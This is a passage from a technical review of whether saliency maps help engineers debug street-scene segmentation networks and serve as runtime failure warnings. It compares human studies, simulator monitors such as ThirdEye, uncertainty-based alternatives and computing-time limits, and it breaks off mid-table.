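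The robustness measure is weak because it compares only the map's average saliency before and after a change in brightness. A four-pixel map that changes from [1, 0, 0, 0] to [0, 0, 0, 1] has an average of 0.25 both times, so its sensitivity is zero even though a different pixel is highlighted. Plain gradients may score well partly because most of their values are close to zero at every brightness level.

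To measure localisation, the researchers counted the pixels with at least 80 per cent of the map's maximum value and compared them with the object's true outline. If the network labels a patch of wall as a person, a faithful map may highlight the wall and get a lower localisation score as a result. Feature ablation and LIME have identical localisation scores for both classes. The researchers suggest this is because both methods perturb the image, but it could also mean that both used the same predefined regions.

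The complexity metric uses the Gini index, which is near 0 when saliency is spread evenly and near 1 when a few pixels hold most of it. Mastroianni and Sager-Müller prefer concentrated maps because they think only the object's pixels should count as important. Yet they praise Grad-CAM for also showing context such as the road.

The researchers ranked Grad-CAM first, followed by feature ablation and LIME. They dropped plain gradients because the maps were hard to interpret, despite good scores for robustness and concentration. They neither randomised the networks' weights nor measured the drop in score after deleting the highlighted pixels, so their ranking doesn't show which method best matches what the networks used. An engineer choosing a method for street scenes would need to add a deletion test on a network trained for driving, and delete an equal area of unhighlighted pixels as a control.

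## Studies of people using saliency maps to find errors

Even a faithful saliency map helps offline diagnosis only if the engineer draws the right conclusion from it. Automatic tests of maps can't check this, but several controlled studies have measured what people do when given maps. These studies used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about segmentation.

### Deciding whether a network is ready for sale

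In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells networks for classifying animals. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated whether the network was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

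The study compared a normal network with several defective ones. One had random weights in its last layer, and another was trained on random labels. A third was trained on images in which each dog breed always had the same background, such as a highway behind every pug. The researchers also showed the normal network images of breeds it had never seen.

Participants clearly rejected the network in most of the defective conditions, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The background bias was a better test of the maps. The researchers showed this network dogs on the backgrounds it had learned, where its labels would tend to be right. These are the average ratings:

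| Saliency method | Normal network | Network with background bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants who saw maps from the first two methods were suspicious of the biased network, though some still recommended it. Those who saw integrated gradients rated it slightly higher than the normal network. Every group saw maps, so the low ratings may partly reflect the odd images. A tester who sees every pug in front of a highway might suspect the background even without a map.

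In their 2022 study of unsuspected biases, Adebayo and colleagues included a group that saw only the predictions. This study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some of them that the network might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for a dog-breed classifier:

| What participants saw | No warning, normal network | No warning, biased network | Warning, normal network | Warning, biased network |
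|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad seems to have helped a little, since participants rated the biased network a point lower than the normal one. However, a median rating of 3 means they were undecided, even after a warning. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the biased network. These scores measure how much a class depends on a concept named in advance, so someone must already suspect that concept. One-point differences may also be unreliable, because people who saw only predictions rated the biased network higher than the normal one after a warning.

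### Believing wrong predictions

A convincing map can make a wrong prediction look right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how often this happens with 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. The average participant knew little about machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

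When shown Grad-CAM maps with photographs of birds, participants believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With everyday photographs, they believed 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But they compared the results with chance rather than with a group without maps, because people with neither class names nor maps would have had nothing to judge. The study therefore does not show how much the maps increased participants' tendency to believe wrong predictions.

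In another task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps of the same bird for four classes and had to choose the correct class. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. They were better at identifying the class the network had wrongly chosen, which they did 53.6 per cent of the time.

Participants' confidence in the prediction was almost unrelated to how well the map fitted the object. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study's questionnaires for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which is unreliable. This criticism applies less to the task of choosing among four maps, where each answer was either right or wrong.

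Participants nevertheless valued explanations. For high-risk uses, with driving as the example, they would on average switch to a network without explanations only if it was at least 10.9 percentage points more accurate. If the explanations don't help people notice errors, this preference could do harm by leading them to use a less accurate network.

### Predicting what a network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood a network by showing them images with its predictions and saliency maps, then asking them to predict its output on new images without maps. Someone who has learned that a network relies on snow, for example, should be able to predict its mistakes on other snowy scenes.

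The study recruited 1,150 online workers for three tests. The first used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the image. The second used two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. In the third, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images shown. One group saw no maps, and another saw uninformative maps that did not depend on the network. Each person took part in only one condition.

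The usefulness score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, combined over three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
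| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the final round of the husky test, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's output correctly 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for those who had seen no maps. This is good evidence that saliency maps can help people understand a network's bias. In the fox test, which is closer to ordinary debugging, no method did better than showing no maps.

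Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with foxes because they show where the network's evidence is, but not what that evidence is. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Scores on deletion tests did not predict how useful a method would be, so a faithful map can still be of little help to its reader.

### From a label to a mask

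The husky result is encouraging for finding context bias in street scenes. A bicycle parked beside a pedestrian is a separate object, so a map can highlight it much as it can highlight the snow behind a husky. But if the network labels a pedestrian as a rider because of the pose of her arms, maps for both classes may highlight the arms, and an engineer would face the same difficulty as the people who studied the foxes.

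Engineers working offline also have advantages that these participants lacked, such as true labels and the ability to edit the image. They can spend hours on a single error, whereas the Grad-CAM tasks in the study by Kim and colleagues took about seven minutes on average. But experience alone may not be enough, since most participants in the 2020 study knew some machine learning and still relied mainly on the predicted labels.

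Someone debugging a segmentation network sees a predicted mask, which contains much more information than a single label. A person-shaped patch on an empty wall is an obvious error even without a saliency map, so the map adds little when the task is only to find errors. The saliency map matters more when the engineer is looking for the cause of an error, but the predicted mask can be misleading in that task.

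Saliency maps for segmentation often resemble the predicted mask, which can mislead an engineer looking for the cause of an error. Suppose a network labels a cyclist as a person, and the map highlights her whole body. The engineer might conclude that the network relied on her body and rule out the building behind her, but the map might look much the same even if the building had caused the error. Because the mask and the map come from the same network, their agreement does not independently confirm the engineer's conclusion.

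It might help to display only the context map, or to show the maps for "rider" and "person" side by side. If the two maps look the same, the engineer has learned little about why the network predicted one class rather than the other.

Very few studies with people have tested explanations for segmentation. *PiPS* (2026) presents explanations that compare parts of a segmented object with example image patches, and includes a survey with 26 valid responses. The survey asked people to judge the quality of the explanations, among other things, but did not ask them to find faults in a network. High ratings would be weak evidence that the explanations help people find errors, because people in the bird study believed many wrong predictions.

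### Displays for passengers and drivers

A passenger display runs while the vehicle drives, but a person reads it and software does not act on it. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested displays that coloured road users and traffic signs by class. These displays showed the segmentation itself, not saliency maps.

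The first study was online and had 32 participants, who watched videos of a simulated drive. One video had no display, and the others showed the segmentation either on a tablet in the car or as an overlay on the view through the windows. With an overlay of both moving and static objects, self-rated situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them) rose from 16.25 to 19.56. Trust rose from 4.29 to 5.17, just short of statistical significance. Participants reported less mental workload with this overlay than with either tablet display.

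The simulation coloured every object perfectly, so the researchers ran a second online study with a real video from the city of Ulm. They segmented it with Panoptic-DeepLab, a network trained on Cityscapes, and left its flickering labels visible to show its uncertainty. The 41 participants watched the video with and without the overlay. Situation awareness again rose with the overlay, from 16.61 to 21.02, but trust hardly changed (3.31 and 3.32), and neither workload nor usability differed significantly.

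Average trust ratings may hide opposite reactions. One participant wrote that the overlay revealed how poor the car's recognition was, and that they had trusted the car too much without it. Yet participants as a group rated the car's recognition abilities higher when they saw the overlay. Colley and colleagues measured participants' impressions of videos, but not whether anyone noticed a dangerous error or took control in time. Adding a saliency map would give passengers a second layer of colours to interpret, and we can't tell from these results whether that would help.

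In *How Machine Perception Relates to Human Perception*, Herbig, Wiehr and colleagues (2018) used "saliency" in its older sense of what catches a person's eye. They were interested in handovers, when an automated vehicle asks the driver to take control and the driver must quickly understand the scene. They proposed comparing what a segmentation network recognises well with what a driver is likely to notice.

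One study used a computer model of visual attention in place of human participants and compared its output with a network's IoU on Cityscapes images. It did not test drivers or a handover. The network generally did better on eye-catching parts of foreground objects, such as people and cars, but worse on eye-catching parts of the background. Bicycles and trains were exceptions. The attention model uses only colour, brightness and orientation, so it ignores the driver's task and experience.

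### The missing study with engineers

No study seems to have measured whether engineers find more faults in a segmentation network when they have saliency maps. A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 with engineers or safety assessors as participants found none. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) distinguishes locating a fault from explaining how and why a failure happened, and a useful experiment would measure whether saliency maps help with each.

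Building the test networks is feasible. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) planted faults in DeepLabV3 segmentation networks and had an AI agent diagnose and repair them, without telling it whether a fault was present. In the first round, the agent repaired all 15 faulty networks and left the three healthy ones alone. In a harder second round, it repaired 11 of 17. These were deployment faults, such as flipped filters, so an experiment on saliency would also need biases learned from training data, such as labeling people as riders whenever a bicycle is nearby.

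Engineers would be randomly assigned to groups that all get the same frames, predicted masks, true labels and accuracy figures. One group would also get saliency maps, and another could get decoys, such as blurred copies of the predicted masks coloured to look like saliency maps. If the decoys helped as much as the real maps, the benefit would not come from information about the network's evidence.

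Studies need to include healthy networks as well as faulty ones, because maps might just make engineers report more faults, whether or not the faults exist. Suppose engineers with maps report a fault in 80 per cent of faulty networks and 60 per cent of healthy ones, while those without maps report one in 60 per cent of faulty networks and 20 per cent of healthy ones. If half of the networks are faulty, engineers with maps find more of the faulty networks, but only 57 per cent of their reports are correct, compared with 75 per cent without maps.

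The study would need only about 170 inspections per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50 to 65 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each engineer inspected eight networks, each group would need at least 22 engineers, and probably more because results from the same engineer tend to be similar. The engineers should also be free to edit frames and rerun the network, as they would at work, so that the study can measure whether saliency maps help them find the right edit sooner.

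## Driving-simulator tests of saliency as a failure warning

No engineer reads the saliency maps at runtime, so software has to decide from each map whether to warn. Researchers have tested this on driving networks that output a steering angle, but no published study appears to have tested it on a network that segments street scenes.

### From a map to an alarm

One approach uses a fixed formula to reduce each map to a score, such as its average brightness. The software learns the score's usual range during normal driving and raises an alarm when the score leaves that range. The other approach trains a second network to predict from the map how wrong the first network is. This requires many examples of errors, while the fixed score requires only examples of normal driving. But an unusual score doesn't necessarily mean the network is wrong.

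If the score stays below 0.20 in 95 per cent of the one-second windows of a normal drive, a threshold of 0.20 will produce false alarms in about 5 per cent of windows on similar roads. A threshold of 0.25 might cut this to 1 per cent, but it would miss a failure that raises the score only to 0.22.

A threshold also assumes that a score of 0.20 means the same thing in every frame. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) criticises earlier saliency methods for segmentation because their values can't be compared across images or objects to separate false detections from correct ones. Rescaling every map to a maximum of 1 would make the values even harder to compare.

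### Why most alarms can be false

Failures are rare in ordinary driving, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If π is the share of windows that come just before a failure, r the share of those windows that trigger an alarm, and f the share of normal windows that do, then

share of alarms that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a vehicle drives for 100 hours and its network fails ten times. The drive has 360,000 one-second windows, ten of which come just before a failure. The table shows three possible thresholds, with invented figures for the failures caught:

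| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 of 10 | 18,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 360 | 2.4% |
| 0.001% | 6 of 10 | 3.6 | 62% |

At the first setting, the monitor catches nearly every failure but raises a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. At the last setting, most of its alarms are correct, but it misses four failures in ten.

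Requiring an alarm in two successive windows would reduce the 18,000 false alarms to 900 if the windows were independent. But successive seconds of driving look much alike, so the real reduction would be smaller. The rule would also shorten the warning time by a second.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is much higher in a test with many failures. With 100 windows before failures and 1,000 normal windows, the monitor at the first setting would raise 99 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 66 per cent. On the 100-hour drive, its precision would be 0.05 per cent.

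### Predicting steering errors from maps

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict the errors of a driving network. The driving network, PilotNet, is a small convolutional network that predicts the steering-wheel angle from a front camera image. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images and made its saliency maps with VisualBackProp, which combines the averaged features of successive layers.

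The second network had the same design as PilotNet but took the saliency map as its input. It learned to predict the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the reference angle for the same frame. The researchers made the training maps with a weakly trained version of PilotNet because an accurate one would have made too few errors to learn from.

They did not induce any failures with bad weather or faulty networks. A frame counted as unsafe if PilotNet's angle was wrong by more than five degrees. For comparison, they trained the same predictor on the camera images instead of the maps. The table gives the percentage of unsafe frames that each version caught:

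| Steering angle | Saliency maps | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42 | 18 |
| 30–60° | 56 | 51 |
| 60–90° | 68 | 68 |

The maps helped most on gentle curves, where they more than doubled the share of unsafe frames caught. But Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so the predictor trained on maps may have caught more unsafe frames just by flagging more frames overall. A predictor that flagged every frame would score 100 per cent in all three rows.

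The five-degree limit is also a loose measure of danger. PilotNet had no route information, so at an intersection it could predict a different turn from the one the driver intended. This counts as a large steering error even if the road was clear in both directions. The study also analyzed each frame separately, so it did not measure warning time.

### ThirdEye

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested a fixed score in the Udacity driving simulator, where the network's steering determined whether the car left the road. The network, DAVE-2, has five convolutional and five fully connected layers and outputs a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees. It drove laps of a track at a constant 30 miles per hour.

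The evaluation covered 349 failures, all cases of the car leaving the track. About a third came from weather and lighting the network had not seen in training. In 21 "extreme" laps, the simulator added rain, snow, fog or darkness and changed the overall light. In 30 "moderate" laps, it added only rain, snow or fog, each at ten intensities. The rest came from 20 sunny laps driven by "mutants", versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate faults such as wrongly labelled training data.

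ThirdEye computes what the paper calls attention maps, which are SmoothGrad maps of the steering output, using 20 noisy copies of each frame. It then reduces each map to one of three scores:

- the average value of the map;
- the average change from the previous map;
- the error an autoencoder makes when it compresses and rebuilds the map, after training only on maps from normal driving.

The software takes the highest score in each window of frames. It fits a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets the threshold at the distribution's 95th percentile, for an expected false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The baseline, SelfOracle, applies an autoencoder to the camera images and does not use the driving network.

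Each cell below gives precision and then recall (the share of failures that triggered an alarm), in per cent. Both are averages over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Cause of failure | Average value | Change between maps | Rebuilding error | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 39 / 90 | 30 / 100 | 27 / 89 | 23 / 87 |
| Moderate conditions | 44 / 78 | 34 / 96 | 34 / 98 | 23 / 98 |
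| Mutants | 82 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 48 / 74 |
| All | 55 / 89 | 44 / 99 | 44 / 96 | 31 / 86 |

The score based on change caught 99 per cent of failures, and 98 per cent three seconds ahead, when the car was about 40 metres from leaving the track. ThirdEye's advantage was clearest with the mutants, because the camera images were ordinary and SelfOracle had little to detect until the car was already drifting, whereas ThirdEye's maps came from the faulty network itself.

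Stocco and colleagues report a 49 per cent improvement over SelfOracle on the F₃ score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

That figure may overstate the difference. For SelfOracle in extreme conditions, the paper reports an F₃ of 33, but a precision of 23 and a recall of 87 give about 68. Averaging over weather types could explain some of this gap, and other entries also differ from the F₃ formula. For example, the paper reports 79 for ThirdEye's reconstruction error in extreme conditions, where the formula gives about 72. If 68 replaced 33, the overall improvement would be about 24 per cent.

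High recall three seconds ahead may also overstate how well ThirdEye predicts failures, because the paper's description of its metrics takes false alarms from the normal sunny laps. A monitor that sounded continuously in snow would then catch every failure on a snowy lap without any penalty for sounding while the car drove safely. The paper also describes its precision figures as coming from abnormal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with taking false alarms from sunny laps. Showing that ThirdEye predicts particular failures, and doesn't just detect bad weather, would require counting its alarms during the safe parts of the bad-weather laps.

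The formula for change between maps has a weakness too. As printed, it is

change = (1/n) Σ (hₜ(i) − hₜ₋₁(i)), summed over the n values of the map,

where hₜ is the current map and hₜ₋₁ the previous one. Positive and negative differences cancel, so this equals the change in the map's average value. If the saliency moved from the lane markings to the trees and its total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The paper says that its scores are all positive, so the software may take absolute values at some point. If it does so for each pixel, this weakness disappears.

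### A retest against uncertainty estimates

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with monitors that use no saliency maps. The three researchers, two of whom had worked on ThirdEye, used the same simulations and counted 265 failures.

One rival was a deep ensemble, several copies of DAVE-2 trained from different random starting points. The more their steering angles differ for a frame, the higher the uncertainty. The other, MC dropout, runs a single network many times while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and measures how much the angle varies. The last four columns give F₃ scores, and all figures are in per cent:

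| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Mutants | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| MC dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

An ensemble of five steering-angle networks therefore gave much better warnings than the saliency maps, with far less computation. ThirdEye's precision was 24 per cent, so about three in four of its alarms were false, even though the test contained many failures.

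The ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle also reversed, although ThirdEye remained clearly better on the mutants. Grewal and colleagues matched the length of each window to the simulation's actual frame rate, where the earlier study used 15 frames throughout, and they set SelfOracle's threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If such choices can reverse a ranking on the same recordings, neither study is strong evidence about which would work better on a road.

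All the scores in this comparison are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best threshold for each monitor from results on the test data. They also had to retrain DAVE-2 to build the ensembles, which they then applied to existing recordings, so the networks in an ensemble were apparently not the ones steering the car. On the mutant laps, these networks may have disagreed because the car was approaching the edge of the road, a view that rarely appeared in their training data, and not because they had the mutant's fault.

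The ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms in the windows one and two seconds before a failure. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the normal driving amounted to a few laps. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 1,000 independent windows, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or roughly 1,000 false alarms in 100 hours.

### From steering to segmentation

The main limit of all this evidence is that the monitored networks output a steering angle, not a segmentation. DAVE-2 has one output per frame, so there is only one map and one score to monitor. A segmentation network may predict dozens of segments in a frame, and each would need its own target region, map and threshold. Averaging over the whole frame would be simpler, but the map for one distant cyclist would hardly affect the average.

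Objects that the network misses completely would have no target region of their own. To catch a pedestrian labelled "road", the monitor would have to detect something odd in a small part of the saliency map for a large, mostly correct road segment.

In the simulator, failure was clearly defined as the car leaving the track. Segmentation has no such clear definition, because a wrong label may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where the object is and what the planner does with the label. A transfer study would first have to specify which segmentation errors the monitor should catch, such as any person or vehicle the network misses within braking distance.

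"Normal" driving also meant only one car on a track in sunshine. In a city, the saliency maps of correctly labelled riders will vary with the bicycle, the background and the distance. This variation might widen the score's usual range so much that errors fall inside it. A study would have to estimate the range in some cities and measure false alarms in others, over many hours of ordinary driving.

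The test set should also include errors that last for many frames, because a score based on change between saliency maps would miss an error if the map stayed steady throughout.

The choice of saliency method could also matter, since ThirdEye used only SmoothGrad. *XMutant* (2025) used ThirdEye's change score in its system-level tests and found that the best explanation method depended on the domain and the level of testing.

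### Warnings from the segmentation output itself

A saliency monitor would also have to compete with simpler signals that already work on street scenes. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues describe one such method, MetaSeg, in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*. MetaSeg assesses each predicted segment using the network's class probabilities. It measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes (their entropy), the gap between the two highest probabilities, and how ragged the segment's outline is. A simple statistical model then estimates whether the segment overlaps any real object of its class.

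On the Cityscapes validation images, MetaSeg reached an AUROC of 87.7 per cent with the stronger of two versions of DeepLabv3+, compared with 77.9 per cent for entropy alone. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad segment as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A related model that estimated each segment's IoU accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in IoU, compared with 49 per cent for entropy alone.

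MetaSeg's advantage was smaller when measured by accuracy. It classified 81.9 per cent of segments correctly, compared with 74.9 per cent for a naive baseline that ignored the image. On KITTI videos, Rottmann and colleagues tracked segments over up to ten earlier frames, which raised the AUROC to 88.7 per cent at best. The extra frames helped one type of statistical model more than another.

MetaSeg can't flag an object that has no segment. To find missed objects, the researchers divide each class's probability by how common the class is, then label the pixel with the class that has the highest result. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.90 for road and 0.05 for person, and road makes up 40 per cent of all pixels and person 1 per cent. The results are 2.25 for road and 5 for person, so the label becomes person. This rule finds more of the rare objects, but it will also produce more false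 detections of people.

Besnier, Picard and Briot (2021), in *Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, designed a monitor to trigger a fallback, such as handing control to a person. They trained a second network, the observer, to agree with the segmentation network where its prediction is reliable and to disagree where it isn't. The disagreement at a pixel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

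D = Σ p(c) × log( p(c) / q(c) ), summed over the classes c,

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities from the segmentation network and the observer. If both give 0.9 for rider and 0.1 for person, D is 0. If the observer reverses the two, D is about 1.76. The monitor accepts a pixel's label only when D is below a threshold.

The researchers tested the monitor on the CamVid road images with a network called Bayesian SegNet. They set each threshold so that 95 per cent of accepted labels were correct, then measured recall, here the share of the prediction that the monitor could accept. The second column shows the results for images to which they added an artificial patch of sun glare.

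| Monitor | Recall, ordinary images (%) | Recall, glare (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 81.0 | 1.0 |
| MC dropout, 50 runs | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Observer | 87.3 | 68.4 |
| Observer trained on random patches, not glare | – | 46.7 |

On ordinary images, the observer performed about as well as 50 runs of MC dropout. With glare, MC dropout could accept almost nothing at the required accuracy, while the observer still accepted more than two-thirds if its training had included glare. Its recall was about 20 points lower when it was trained on a different disturbance, and this lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform on an unfamiliar one.

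A fallback might still occur very often. With glare, only 23 per cent of images had more than three-quarters of their pixels accepted, so a vehicle that required this much would trigger the fallback in the other 77 per cent. The 95 per cent target is also an average over pixels, so large areas of correctly labelled road could meet it even if every distant pedestrian were mislabelled. Besnier and colleagues did not connect the monitor to a vehicle or a simulator, so the fallback remains untested.

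Other monitors use different signals. *FSNet* (2021) trains a failure detector together with the segmentation network, using that network's internal features, and reports improvements of 9 to 12 per cent over earlier methods at finding mislabelled pixels on Cityscapes, BDD100k and Mapillary. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder much as SelfOracle does. It compares how well the autoencoder rebuilds current images with how well it rebuilt the training images, and found that a larger difference correlated strongly with worse segmentation.

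Monitors based on probabilities have the most trouble with confident errors, and recent work addresses these by examining the predicted mask. *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection* (Turco, Fezza and colleagues, 2025) uses the area, position, symmetry and shape of segments. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) presents TCSR-Monitor, which combines confidence, mask geometry, temporal consistency and image quality into one risk score. If a confident mask suddenly shrinks or jumps between frames, the score can rise even though the network's probabilities stay high. TCSR-Monitor needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, but its developers built it for surgical images, where the camera and scene move differently than in traffic.

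### Whether a saliency map would add anything

A saliency-based alarm could do well in a test and still be useless if the network's output already contained the same information. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested for this problem in monitors that use a driving network's internal features. They studied two networks, LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans a path. They defined failure as an average lane error above 0.5 metres for LaneSegNet and an average path error above 2 metres for VAD.

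| Information available to the monitor | LaneSegNet, AUROC | VAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features only | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs only (for VAD, also the vehicle's state and driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

The internal features predicted failures well, but the monitors without them did better. Adding the features to the output-based monitor for LaneSegNet changed its AUROC by −0.014 (95 per cent interval −0.035 to 0.008), so there was no clear benefit. The features also did not clearly help with VAD, even when Advani and colleagues defined failure by events the output-based monitor could not observe, such as contact with the road boundary.

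The same test would suit saliency maps, although they differ from internal features in also depending on gradients or on changes to the image. Researchers could build the best monitor they can from class probabilities, segment shapes and temporal consistency, then add saliency scores and compare the two versions on the same frames at the same false-alarm rate. If the version with saliency scores caught more of the confident errors, the maps would be adding information that the other inputs lack.

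*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* makes the nearest attempt for segmentation. It experiments with a classifier that uses features of saliency maps to tell correct segmentations from incorrect ones. The approach assumes that saliency maps for correct and incorrect segmentations differ. Even if they do, a saliency map that resembles the predicted mask might reveal an error only through the mask's odd shape, which MetaSeg can measure without a saliency map.

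A monitor can also explain its alarms without saliency. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one that learns human-readable rules for when perception becomes unreliable.

No one seems to have tested a saliency-based alarm on a physical vehicle. *MarMot* (2023) comes closest, testing a monitor based on metamorphic testing both in simulation and on a small-scale physical vehicle. Metamorphic testing involves changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, mirroring the camera image should reverse the steering angle. The monitor anticipated failures about as well as SelfOracle, ensembles and MC dropout, or better, but the paper leaves a comparison with explanation-based monitors to future work.

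## Computing time and the safety evidence needed in a moving vehicle

Even if a saliency alarm worked in a simulator, it would have to run on a vehicle's own computer and finish in time for the vehicle to respond. If the camera delivers 10 frames a second, the computer has 100 milliseconds per frame for segmentation, prediction, planning and the saliency map.

### The time for one map

Grid saliency improves its mask over 80 steps, and each step runs the network forward and backward. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, the map for one region takes 2.4 seconds, or 24 frames at 10 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, while hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 14 metres. ThirdEye's alarms in the simulator came at most three seconds before the car left the track, so a delay of 2.4 seconds would use up most of the warning time.

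Extra processors would not shorten the delay, because each step starts from the mask that the previous step produced. With 24 processors, a vehicle could start a new map at every frame, but each map would still describe the scene as it was 2.4 seconds earlier.

The table compares grid saliency with other methods, assuming a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20. These times are illustrative, not measured.

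| Method | Passes for one region | Time for one region | Time for 20 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or element-wise gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 s | 0.41 s |
| SmoothGrad, 25 noisy copies | 25 forward, 25 backward | 0.75 s | 10 s |
| Occlusion, 14 by 14 grid | 197 forward | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Grid saliency, 80 steps | 80 forward, 80 backward | 2.4 s | 48 s |
| RISE, 2,000 masks | 2,000 forward | 20 s | 20 s |

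Only a gradient map of a single region fits within 100 milliseconds. Occlusion and RISE take no longer for 20 regions than for one, because each masked frame gives new scores for every pixel. Their passes are also independent, so 20 processors could finish the occlusion map in about 0.1 seconds. But a vehicle with that much spare computing power could instead run the kind of ensemble that outperformed ThirdEye.

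Sakib and colleagues, whose benchmark masked images on a 14 by 14 grid, also prefer element-wise gradients under strict time limits, but they do not report times in seconds. Their images were 224 by 224 pixels, and a full Cityscapes frame has about 42 times as many pixels.

Measured times can be much longer than expected from the number of passes. Plain gradients, for example, took 18 seconds in the tests by Mastroianni and Sager-Müller. Engineers would therefore have to time the complete software on the vehicle's own hardware and measure the slowest time as well as the average.

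### Moving an old map with the object

In *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) save time by reusing a saliency map from frame to frame. Their method, IncX, explains object detectors. It works as follows:

1. In the first frame, the detector finds an object. D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, computes a saliency map for it from 1,000 masked copies of the frame.
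2. In the next frame, the detector runs as usual. A tracker predicts where the earlier box should be and matches it with the new box that overlaps the prediction best.
3. IncX moves and scales the old map to follow the change in the box.
4. It then looks for a set of highly salient pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object when the rest of the frame is blank. It tries several saliency thresholds, starting near the one that worked in the previous frame, and runs the detector for each.

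If the centre of the box moves from c to c′ and the box grows by a factor g, the new map is

M′(q) = M( c + (q − c′) / g ).

If the centre moves from (600, 400) to (630, 404) and the box grows by 10 per cent, the pixel at (641, 404) gets the saliency that (610, 400) had in the earlier frame. The calculation assumes that the object is rigid, doesn't rotate and stays in full view.

Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested IncX with three detectors on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. They used five 100-frame clips each from BDD100k, KITTI and VIPER, and ten videos from nuScenes. For comparison, they also ran D-RISE on every frame. The ranges cover the three detectors:

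| Dataset | D-RISE (seconds) | IncX (seconds) | Speed-up | Correlation between the maps | Overlap of the sufficient pixels (IoU) |
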